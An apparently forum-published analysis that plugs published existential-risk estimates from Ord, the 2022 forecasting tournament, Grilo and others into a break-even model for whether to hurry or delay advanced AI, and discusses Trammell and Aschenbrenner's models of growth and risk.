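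Dai concludes that the most valuable work is to make hidden problems visible to the people who decide. One counterargument, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve some visible problems to learn how to solve the hidden ones. For example, aligning current models may teach researchers skills they need to align much more capable ones.

### How much restraint is there to lose?

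Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, models the effect with a single lab that chooses how capable an AI to deploy. More capability benefits the lab if all goes well but makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety work makes each extra unit of capability less dangerous, so the lab deploys a more capable AI. If the lab's staff think life without AI would be as bad as the catastrophe, the extra capability exactly offsets the safety work. If they think life without AI would be better than the catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical view, they deploy nothing until AI is safe enough to be worth the risk. After that point, further safety work lowers the chance of survival.

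Compensation is strong only when people are holding back a lot for the sake of safety, as aviation illustrates. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, because pilots and passengers had little to gain from recklessness.

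A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI developers show any "meaningful restraint". If they will move at full speed whatever the danger, safety work can't make them go faster, so all of it helps. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but saw a good chance of this changing as AI became capable enough to offer enormous benefits at a large risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, may be an early case of safety work speeding up deployment. It makes models more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

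Evidence from other fields is mixed. Trammell cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and notes that the effect seems especially strong in NASCAR racing. Many other studies, however, have found little or no such effect. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems that could make alignment work increase large-scale risks, and suggests ways to mitigate each.

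The analysis changes again when developers compete. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when competitors deploy, because it enters all their payoffs equally and cancels out. If that is right, making the catastrophe less severe wouldn't bring deployment forward. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result for two firms that can see each other's progress. Both firms race when the danger of outrunning safety is low and hold back when it is high. Safety work that reduces this danger could therefore lead them to race instead of holding back.

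But Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Binder's threshold behaves in a similar way. A single technique lowers *r* but not the threshold, so a selfish government launches sooner at the same level of risk. A lasting increase in *k* lowers the threshold. If safety research speeds up from 10% to 20% a year, the government that fears nuclear war waits until the risk falls to 4.8% instead of 9.1%, because waiting achieves more.

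## Ord's and other published risk estimates put into the model

Binder and Denkenberger both assumed a background hazard of 0.1% a year, without deriving it from estimates of particular dangers. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for dangers other than AI come to 0.094% a year.

Ord's figures suit the model because one person made them all, using the same definition and time period. Michael Aird wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that he knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive.

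### Ord's table

Each row is Ord's estimate of the chance that a danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Danger | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
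| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |

"Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, the loss of species, and running out of critical resources. "Other human-made risks" covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, contact with aliens, and radical scientific experiments.

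Without AI, the rows add up to 8.99%, which gives a *b* of 0.094% a year under the century formula. With AI, they add up to 19%, more than Ord's total of 1 in 6, partly because of rounding and partly because humanity can lose its future only once. Starting from Ord's total and removing a 10% AI risk gives a *b* of 0.077% a year, so the choice of method makes little difference.

Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks make up 96% of the background risk. Unforeseen risks, which are dangers nobody has yet identified, make up over a third of the total. Nuclear war, often the first example people give of a reason to hurry, makes up about 1%.

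### The break-even on Ord's numbers

With a transition risk of 10%, a year's delay lowers humanity's chance of success by 0.085 percentage points, which is 0.094 multiplied by the 0.9 chance that the AI transition goes well. To make up for this, research during the year has to lower the AI risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or 0.85% of that risk. If research removed 0.85% of the remaining risk every year, halving it would take 82 years.

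This is a low threshold, and much of it comes from dangers that are still largely in the future. If we count only nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics, and astronomical and geological risks, the total is 0.32% over the century, or a *b* of 0.0032% a year. Research then needs to remove only 0.029% of the AI risk each year. At that rate, halving the risk would take about 2,400 years.

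Leaving out engineered pandemics entirely is too strict, since biotechnology already poses some danger. Adding Ord's whole figure for them raises *b* to about 0.037% and shortens the halving time to about 207 years, which is still very slow progress. The break-even gets near 1% a year only if one also counts the unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers and assumes that a safe superintelligence would end them.

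The same equation can be solved for the background hazard that would justify speed. If research removes 10% of a 10% risk each year, hurrying lowers total risk only if *b* is above 1.1% a year. Over a century, that is a 67% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The requirement falls in proportion to the pace of research:

| Share of AI risk removed each year | Speed wins if *b* is above | Same hazard over a century | Multiple of Ord's *b* |
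|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 11% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 0.22% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.56% | 43% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1.11% | 67% | 11.8 |

Someone who accepts Ord's numbers can still favour speed, but only if they think safety research achieves very little. If research reduces AI risk by 1% a year, speed and delay are nearly equal. The best wait is about 15 years, and it improves humanity's chances by only 0.1 percentage points.

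Few people have published a background hazard close to 1.1% a year. In a database of existential risk estimates last updated in May 2020, Aird converted many of them to yearly rates. The highest figure for total risk came from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. That works out at 0.71% a year, which is still below 1.1% even though it includes AI and seems to cover collapses from which people might recover. Willard Wells estimated a yearly extinction risk of 0.3–0.4% in 2009, and Fergus Simpson estimated a yearly global catastrophic risk of 0.2% in 2016.

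Denkenberger's earlier work on nuclear war suggests a much higher *b* than the 0.1% he later supposed. His 2018 model multiplied the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war by the damage such a war would do to humanity's long-term future. The result was a loss of about 0.29% of that future per year from nuclear war alone. With a 10% AI risk, research would have to remove 2.6% of that risk each year to justify waiting. But the damage figure came from a questionnaire sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including Denkenberger. When Anders Sandberg adapted the model, the loss fell to 0.051% a year.

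### Ord's second look in 2024

Ord revisited four of the risks in a talk published in 2024. He thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were on course for a path between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely, and Ord had attributed much of the existential risk from climate change to extreme warming.

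Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, had left the field.

For pandemics and AI, Ord saw many changes but no clear direction in the overall risk. Vaccine development had become much faster, but language models might help more people make biological weapons. In AI, he worried about the race among large companies and welcomed the new interest from governments. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones coarsely and that none had changed much.

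The break-even is not very sensitive to the estimate of nuclear risk. If the risk from nuclear war were ten times Ord's figure, at 1% over the century, the required research pace would rise from 0.85% to 0.94% a year. A tenfold increase in the risk from engineered pandemics, to 33%, would raise the required pace to more than 4% a year.

Estimates of direct risk also leave out how one threat can increase the risk from others. Ord has guessed that removing climate change from the next century would lower total existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, because it would ease international tensions and free people to work on other problems. A commenter under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks Ord's estimate of extinction from nuclear weapons is too high, but expects an all-out war to make the release of a secret bioweapons arsenal much more likely. A catastrophe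 of this kind should be counted only once in *b*, whichever row it is listed under.

### Forecasters who disagree about everything but the ratio

A second set of figures comes from a single exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. They counted a danger as causing extinction if it reduced the world's population below 5,000.

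Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, nuclear weapons 0.074%, engineered pathogens 0.01%, natural pathogens 0.0018% and other natural causes 0.0043%. The risks other than AI add up to 0.09%. But the median for extinction from any cause was 1%, which leaves 0.62% after subtracting AI, about seven times as much. The totals can differ because the tournament did not ask about every danger and because medians don't have to add up, as the 2008 Oxford survey showed. The two non-AI totals give a *b* of 0.0012% or 0.0080% a year when spread over the 78 years to 2100.

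The specialists were much more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 13 nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 0.55% for nuclear extinction by 2100. The two groups disagreed more about whether a nuclear catastrophe would kill everyone than about how likely one was. An important reason was disagreement about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the biology experts' medians as 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.01% for natural ones. Only seven of these experts answered the final survey on extinction, so their estimates deserve little weight by themselves. Excluding AI, the specialists' estimates add up to 1.56%. Subtracting the AI experts' 3% from the 6% that experts as a whole gave for all causes instead leaves 3%.

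A timing model also needs an estimate of the risk from AI if it arrives, but the main forecasts include the possibility that it never does. A follow-up survey asked for the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts.

With these figures for *r*, and *b* taken from the total for all causes, delay breaks even if research removes 0.79% of the AI risk a year on the superforecasters' estimates and 0.61% on the experts', compared with 0.85% on Ord's. The superforecasters put the background hazard at about a twelfth of Ord's estimate and the AI risk at about a tenth, so the two differences almost cancel. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion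 did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer together, but their break-even rates were already much closer than their risk estimates.

### From natural risks to Grilo's near-zero figures

The evidence on natural extinction is much firmer and gives a lower background hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated a likely upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, and a lower one of 1 in 870,000 a year based on the survival of the whole genus *Homo* over about two million years. Ord's estimates for natural risks total about one in a million a year, which is below both limits. If natural risks were the only reason to hurry, delay would be worthwhile even at the 1 in 87,000 limit and even if research took 6,700 years to halve a 10% AI risk.

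Vasco Grilo, who writes frequently about catastrophic risk on the EA Forum, estimates that the risks from several better-known dangers are many orders of magnitude lower still. He puts the risk of extinction through nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^−12 a year, or about one in 170 billion. This is the geometric mean of two estimates. He got the first, 6.36 × 10^−14, by extrapolating the historical distribution of war deaths. He got the second, 5.53 × 10^−10, by multiplying a 1.31% yearly chance of nuclear weapons being used in war, a 4.22% chance that this would leave the world short of calories, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would cause extinction.

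Adding his estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and terrorism gives a *b* of about 6 × 10^−12. With a 10% AI risk, a year's delay would still break even if research took 13 billion years, nearly the age of the universe, to halve that risk.

Other forum users questioned this degree of confidence. One argued that giving even a little weight to models with higher risks would greatly raise the estimate. Another thought that the record of past species could not support a yearly probability far below one in a billion. Grilo answered that a short record can rule out extreme events if their distribution falls off quickly enough, just as nobody needs to observe a billion people to know that none will grow as tall as the distance to the Sun.

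The objection about weights is the stronger one for a break-even calculation. When two models are equally plausible, the chance of catastrophe next year is the ordinary average of their estimates, and the geometric mean is closer to the lower estimate. The ordinary average of Grilo's two numbers is about 47 times his estimate. Giving just 1% credence to Ord's nuclear figure would put the yearly hazard at about one in ten million. But none of these changes alters the practical conclusion. If Grilo is even roughly right, the dangers he estimated give almost no reason to hurry, and the case for speed has to rest on engineered pandemics and unknown risks, which his total doesn't include.

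*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* lists one author's personal estimates, which it describes as "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed". They put the risk from AI at 50% by 2100 and the risk from everything else at about 4.9%, including 3 percentage points for unknown risks. The institute's mid-2026 survey gives specialists' more recent views, but most of the catastrophes it covered, whether from AI or other causes, would not be existential.

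Here are all of these estimates in Binder's formula:

| Source of the estimates | *b* per year | AI risk *r* | Break-even research pace per year | Time to halve AI risk at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all non-AI risks | 0.094% | 10% | 0.85% | 82 years |
| Ord, excluding engineered, unforeseen and other human-made risks | 0.0032% | 10% | 0.029% | 2,400 years |
| 2008 Oxford survey | 0.16% | 5% | 3.1% | 22 years |
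| Tournament experts, total minus AI | 0.039% | 6% | 0.61% | 110 years |
| Tournament experts, separate risks added | 0.020% | 6% | 0.32% | 220 years |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.0080% | 1% | 0.79% | 88 years |
| Superforecasters, separate risks added | 0.0012% | 1% | 0.11% | 610 years |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, likely natural limit | 0.0011% | 10% | 0.010% | 6,700 years |
| Grilo, four dangers | 0.0000000006% | 10% | 0.000000005% | 13 billion years |
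| *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* | 0.067% | 50% | 0.067% | 1,000 years |
| 2026 survey, rapid AI progress | 0.07% | 10% | 0.6% | 110 years |
| 2026 survey, slow AI progress | 0.06% | 2% | 3.2% | 22 years |

Neither the natural limit nor Grilo's figures include an estimate of AI risk, so those two rows use Ord's 10%. The forum author's risk estimates are spread over 75 years.

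In most rows, research that removed 1% of the AI risk a year would justify some delay. The other two rows require a little over 3%. Removing 10% a year, the pace in Binder's illustration, would justify some delay in every row.

### When a low AI estimate favours speed

In Binder's formula, the lower the AI risk, the faster research has to reduce it to justify waiting. With *b* at Ord's 0.094%, research must remove 3.0% of the remaining AI risk each year if that risk starts at 3%, and 9.3% if it starts at 1%. Someone who takes the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and Ord's estimates for everything else should therefore want AI soon, unless research can remove a quarter of the remaining risk every year. It is easy to combine the estimates this way, because people who doubt that AI is dangerous may still worry about pandemics. But doing so requires a reason to trust Ord about engineered viruses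 and not about AI. The superforecasters' estimates were much lower than his for both, and by a larger factor for viruses.

James Fodor's 2020 reply to Ord is a more extreme case. Aird records his estimates as 0.05% for existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century and 0.0002% for extinction through engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates are 200 times as high for AI and about 17,000 times as high for pandemics. With engineered pandemics as the only background risk, Fodor's figures imply that delay would break even if research reduced the AI risk by about 0.004% of its value each year. Although Fodor meant his numbers mainly to illustrate his disagreement with Ord and considered only one route to an AI catastrophe, they show that scepticism about AI risk does not automatically favour speed.

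A statistical argument in titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) suggests that Ord's AI figure in particular may be too high. The argument applies the optimizer's curse. The top-ranked of several uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate, because exaggerating a risk tends to move it up the ranking and underestimating it tends to move it down.

titotal simulated an analyst who ranks 100 threats. Each threat gets a true probability, drawn from a distribution in which very dangerous threats are much rarer than mild ones. The simulation then multiplies that probability by a random error, which about a third of the time is larger than a factor of 100 in one direction or the other. Over several thousand runs, the analyst typically overestimated the top threat by a factor of 60,000.

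Dividing Ord's AI risk by 50,000 would favour developing AI quickly, even after dividing the engineered, unforeseen and other human-made risks by the same amount. The better-understood dangers would keep the background risk *b* at about 0.0032% a year, while the total AI risk would be only 0.0002%. Humanity runs that much background risk in about 23 days, so a longer delay would add more risk than it removed, even if it made AI perfectly safe.

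titotal warns that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower, and much depends on what the simulation assumes before any evidence about a threat comes in. At its default settings, only about one list in a thousand contains a threat with a true probability above 1%. A reader who has specific reasons to think that AI is dangerous would not start from there. The simulated analyst also reports each raw estimate without allowing for the likely error, whereas a careful one would already have moved the most speculative figures down. The curse is a good reason to distrust the top of any list, but the factor of 50,000 is much less secure.

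### How much precision the estimates can bear

Ord asked readers to treat his figures as the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Aird found even this range surprisingly precise for the subject. A commenter pointed out that the range may only reflect rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about 3.2.

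Ord's margin of error, taken at face value, is wide enough to change the answer. If AI is three times as dangerous as he estimated and every other risk is a third as dangerous, delay breaks even when research removes 0.07% of the AI risk a year. If AI is a third as dangerous and the other risks are three times as dangerous, research has to remove 9.1% a year. These cases are extreme because every estimate would have to be wrong by the full factor of three, and all the errors would have to push the result the same way. A milder error, with the AI risk halved and the others doubled, raises the break-even rate to 3.8%.

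*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts. If that is right, the objection applies at least as strongly to the 3.3% estimate for unforeseen risks, which has no known mechanism behind it and makes up over a third of the background hazard. Dropping all the speculative estimates would leave the timing question unanswered, while dropping only those for AI would unfairly favor speed. The calculation is more useful in reverse, because the reader then only has to judge whether a 67% chance of non-AI catastrophe this century is believable, rather than defend a point estimate.

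Ord's 10% already includes the benefit of safety research that nobody has done yet, because he expects people to respond to the growing danger. He has said that without a serious effort, total existential risk would be one in three, about twice his estimate of the total. Anyone who starts from his 10% and then subtracts future progress therefore counts some of the same research twice.

Ord's figure for AI risk allows for future work to reduce that risk. An AI launched today, without that work, would be more dangerous than the figure implies, which makes delay easier to justify. But his figures for the background risks allow for future effort too. Doubling both the AI risk, to 20%, and the combined background risk, to 18%, lowers the required research pace only slightly, from 0.85% to 0.79% a year.

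Ord's 10% estimate accounts for the chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive this century. He puts the risk at about 20% if it does arrive. The 20% figure is the better input for deciding when to launch. With *b* unchanged, using it more than halves the required pace, to 0.38%.

### Extinction is not the whole of existential risk

The tournament's estimates of *b* are probably too low for the model because they cover only extinction, or something very close to it, while Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by then. If some of those wars ended civilisation for good, the existential risk from nuclear weapons would lie between the two numbers.

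The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the whole background hazard. The superforecasters put the chance of any such catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05%, including 2.13 points from AI. If every non-AI catastrophe were permanent, *b* would be 0.092% a year, nearly the same as Ord's. This is certainly too high, because humanity has recovered from disasters on that scale before. The Black Death, for example, killed a far larger share of Europe's population.

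AI risk also needs correcting, because a system that took control of the world but kept most people alive would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition but would not count as extinction in the tournament. This omission may be bigger for AI than for pandemics, since a virus can't take control of the people who survive it. Replacing extinction with existential risk therefore raises both AI risk and background risk, and it isn't obvious which rises more.

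Grilo corrects the estimates in the opposite direction. He argues that even human extinction might not be existential, because another intelligent species could evolve and achieve something of comparable value. After an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, he expects this to take about 132 million years on average, and he expects the Earth to stay habitable for another billion. The chance of no successor would then be about 0.05%. On this view, *b* should exclude nearly all natural extinction risk. An AI that wiped out humanity and kept control of the planet might leave no room for a successor, so *r* would still include that risk. The argument assumes that intelligence readily evolves again, which is a strong assumption because intelligence has produced a technological civilisation only once in the Earth's history.

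### The Great Filter

*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, presents an argument by Kenzi Amodei that could make *b* much higher. The argument starts from observations of the sky, whereas all the estimates so far start from dangers on Earth.

Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading among them. There must be at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that colonises space that almost nobody gets past, known as the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies in our future, something will probably stop us too, and most things that could do so permanently would be existential catastrophes. One way of reasoning from our own existence makes a future filter more likely, because more civilisations reach our stage if the early steps are easy.

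AI seems unlikely to be the filter, because a superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then spread through space to gather resources would be as visible as its makers would have been. Amodei infers that we should worry less about AI and more about everything else, especially dangers nobody has thought of that come before AI. In the model, this lowers *r* and raises *b*, and both changes favour speed.

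The case for speed depends on how likely a filter is in the near future. Suppose the coming century may hold a filter, a hidden danger that destroys 99% of civilisations at our stage. That would be a hazard of 4.6% a year. If there is no filter, Ord's background rate applies. With a 10% AI risk and research that removes 10% of it a year, moving ahead is better than waiting if the chance of a filter is above about 23%. If the chance is 5%, the average background risk *b* is about 0.32% a year, and waiting is justified if research removes at least 2.9% of the AI risk a year.

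Two commenters in the reading group doubted the argument. One thought the known risks, even combined, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. The other noted that an AI could kill everyone on its planet without colonising the universe, in which case the empty sky gives no reason to lower *r*.

A more basic difficulty is that a strong future filter would also weaken the case for hurrying. Of the vast number of civilisations that would have reached our stage, some would presumably have hurried to build superintelligence. If building it early were a reliable way past the filter, some of their descendants should be visible. So if the silence is evidence for a high *b*, it also casts doubt on the assumption that makes *b* a reason to hurry, namely that safely built AI would end the danger.

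## When technology changes the background risk: Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Every calculation so far has used a single *b* for the whole century. Yet most of Ord's non-AI total comes from engineered pandemics and other dangers that depend on future technology, so the hazard in 2090 may differ greatly from the hazard in 2030. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the hazard depend on the level of technology. They conclude that faster progress across all technologies usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

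Their basic model adds up the yearly hazard over all future time to get the cumulative risk, *X*. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Since technology passes through each level once, the sum can run over levels instead of years. Each level contributes its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the yearly hazard at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed of technological progress. The hazard covers all human-made dangers, including AI, so it is broader than *b*. Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress can only make the total smaller.

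Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and lasts 40 years. The next stage is five times as dangerous and also lasts 40 years, and after that comes a stage with a negligible hazard. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time in both dangerous stages:

| Stage | Yearly hazard | Years at normal speed | Risk added | Years at double speed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
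| Today's technology | 0.1% | 40 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Dangerous technology | 0.5% | 40 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Safe technology | about 0% | all later years | 0 | all later years | 0 |
| Cumulative risk *X* | | | 0.24 | | 0.12 |

The faster path raises the chance of survival from 78.7% to 88.7%, but its cumulative risk of catastrophe is higher until year 56. Over the first 40 years, that risk is 11.3% on the faster path and 3.9% on the slower one.

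In this model, the argument holds however high the peak in risk is, because a higher peak makes avoiding a year there more valuable. A forum user in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument breaks down if the peak is high enough. It does break down if speeding up raises the peak itself.

### Why the hazard has to fall

The result depends on the safe stage at the end. Speed helps if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If the hazard never drops below some positive level, catastrophe is certain in the end at any speed, as in Binder's model, so speed cannot make it more likely.

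The hazard also has to fall fast enough. A decline of a fixed percentage each year, as in the earlier example of arms control and pandemic defences, is enough. A decline in inverse proportion to elapsed time is too slow. The hazard then halves each time the elapsed time doubles, so every doubling adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, which grows without limit.

A permanent acceleration can make survival possible where it was impossible. If the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology, catastrophe is certain when technology grows in proportion to time, but not when it grows with the square of time. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain because it freezes the hazard at some positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the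 nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repeats one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

Even when catastrophe is certain, its date matters to anyone who values a long but finite future. Civilisation would last 10,000 years on average if technology stopped advancing at a hazard of 0.01% a year, but only about 1,000 if technology advanced quickly to a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

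### Safety as a luxury

The basic model offers no reason to expect the hazard to fall. To supply one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard becomes

δ = *c* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *c* is a constant and *x* is the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes. Better technology raises the hazard, and sacrificing consumption lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all its growth on safety can bring the hazard down.

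In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, and its hazard rises as technology advances. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to people and they have a more valuable future to lose, so they spend on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that some economists see between a country's income and its pollution. Faster growth brings the safer years sooner. Expecting growth also makes people more careful now, because a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future.

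Survival is possible only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports this, and their simulation uses a drop somewhat larger than this minimum. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year and growth at 2%. In the simulation, the hazard peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

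A sudden leap that puts technology ten years ahead of schedule raises this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips a decade of hazard. If the leap also added a one-off risk of 1.1%, the gain would disappear.

### The time of perils

Carl Sagan called a period of high but temporary danger a "time of perils". In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) defines the hypothesis as the claim that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. Denkenberger's and Binder's calculations rely on a version in which safe AI ends the danger, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on one in which wealth ends it.

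Thorstad shows that the hypothesis makes reducing risk very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is extremely safe. Suppose the risk is 20% a century, and someone reduces this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century, the reduction is worth about 160 additional centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1% a century instead, it is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the later risk stays at 0.01% but the perils last twenty centuries, it is worth three.

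Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Greater wisdom might help, but the largest countries each hold at least 5% of the world's population, so even uniting them would multiply their reason to care about global risks by twenty at most. Settling other planets mainly protects against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument, but has two main objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. In that draft, danger comes from consumption, whereas bioterrorism and AI become more dangerous as technology advances. The draft also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would rather leave prevention to others.

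The later model addresses the first objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but it doesn't address the second. Carl Shulman makes the second objection more forcefully in a comment quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post that introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft. Shulman argues that humanity would have no nuclear arsenals if it chose its risks collectively and rationally. Fear of conquest can keep countries spending on dangerous technology however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

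Thorstad's paper leaves open the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, setting the question aside as too large. This question matters most for the timing of AI, because the break-even depends on the share of background hazard that AI removes. The length of the future cancels out, since a background catastrophe and an AI catastrophe both forfeit the same future. Anyone who extends Thorstad's scepticism to AI, doubting that it would end the time of perils, has less reason to hurry.

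### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Safety measures improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances, and divide the hazard by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative risk is finite. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, it outpaces the safety measures and catastrophe becomes certain. Binder's model of AI is similar in that transition risk falls with each year of research.

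Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from developing new technologies, rather than from having them. The yearly hazard is then proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time needed to make the same progress, so the total risk stays the same. The economist Chad Jones uses this assumption in a "Russian roulette" model, in which each discovery carries a fixed risk no matter when it happens. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, so the total risk doubles.

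A good safety policy makes speed less harmful here too, because people facing more danger at once spend more on protection. Once that spending has begun, the value of ζ above which a brief acceleration raises total risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, the threshold is 5. This result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new pathogens, and not on measures like protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against reading the model as a thorough study of transition risk.

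In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". It can also be slower than today's. Suppose that at today's speed, having dangerous technology adds 0.05 to cumulative risk over some period of progress and developing it adds 0.20, for a total of 0.25, and that ζ is 2. At half the speed, each source adds 0.10 and the total falls to 0.20. At a quarter of the speed, the total is back to 0.25, and stopping makes it infinite. If having the technology instead adds 0.20 at today's speed and developing it adds 0.05, the safest speed is twice today's.

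2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes the paper to mean that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking". The example shows that this goes too far, because going at half the speed can still be the best choice in a model that rules out a permanent halt.

### All technology, or only AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for the basic model applies to a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. If alignment research, vaccines, treaties and AI all arrived ten years early, AI would be no less safe at its launch, and humanity would skip ten years of background risk. Speeding up AI alone brings the launch forward without the safety work, so *r* is higher, and the model gives no general answer.

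Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of technological progress. They also deny that their results count against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, whose subtitle calls faster AI "the solution to AI risk", nevertheless presents their paper as support for the view that progress makes societies rich and capable enough to handle new dangers.

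An AI pause also differs from the stagnation that makes catastrophe inevitable, because other research continues, and work on pandemic defences and arms control can too. A pause might slow this work, though, because scientists increasingly use AI to do it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years in which safer technologies get ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

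### A century of biology in ten years

AI also changes *b* well before anyone builds a superintelligence. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) challenges the idea that the world needs AI quickly to protect it from engineered pandemics. The essay argues that nobody today knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that even without AI, humanity will probably have that knowledge within a hundred years. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, the knowledge arrives by 2036. Models that refuse to help with weapons don't solve this, because the danger comes from the general advance of science.

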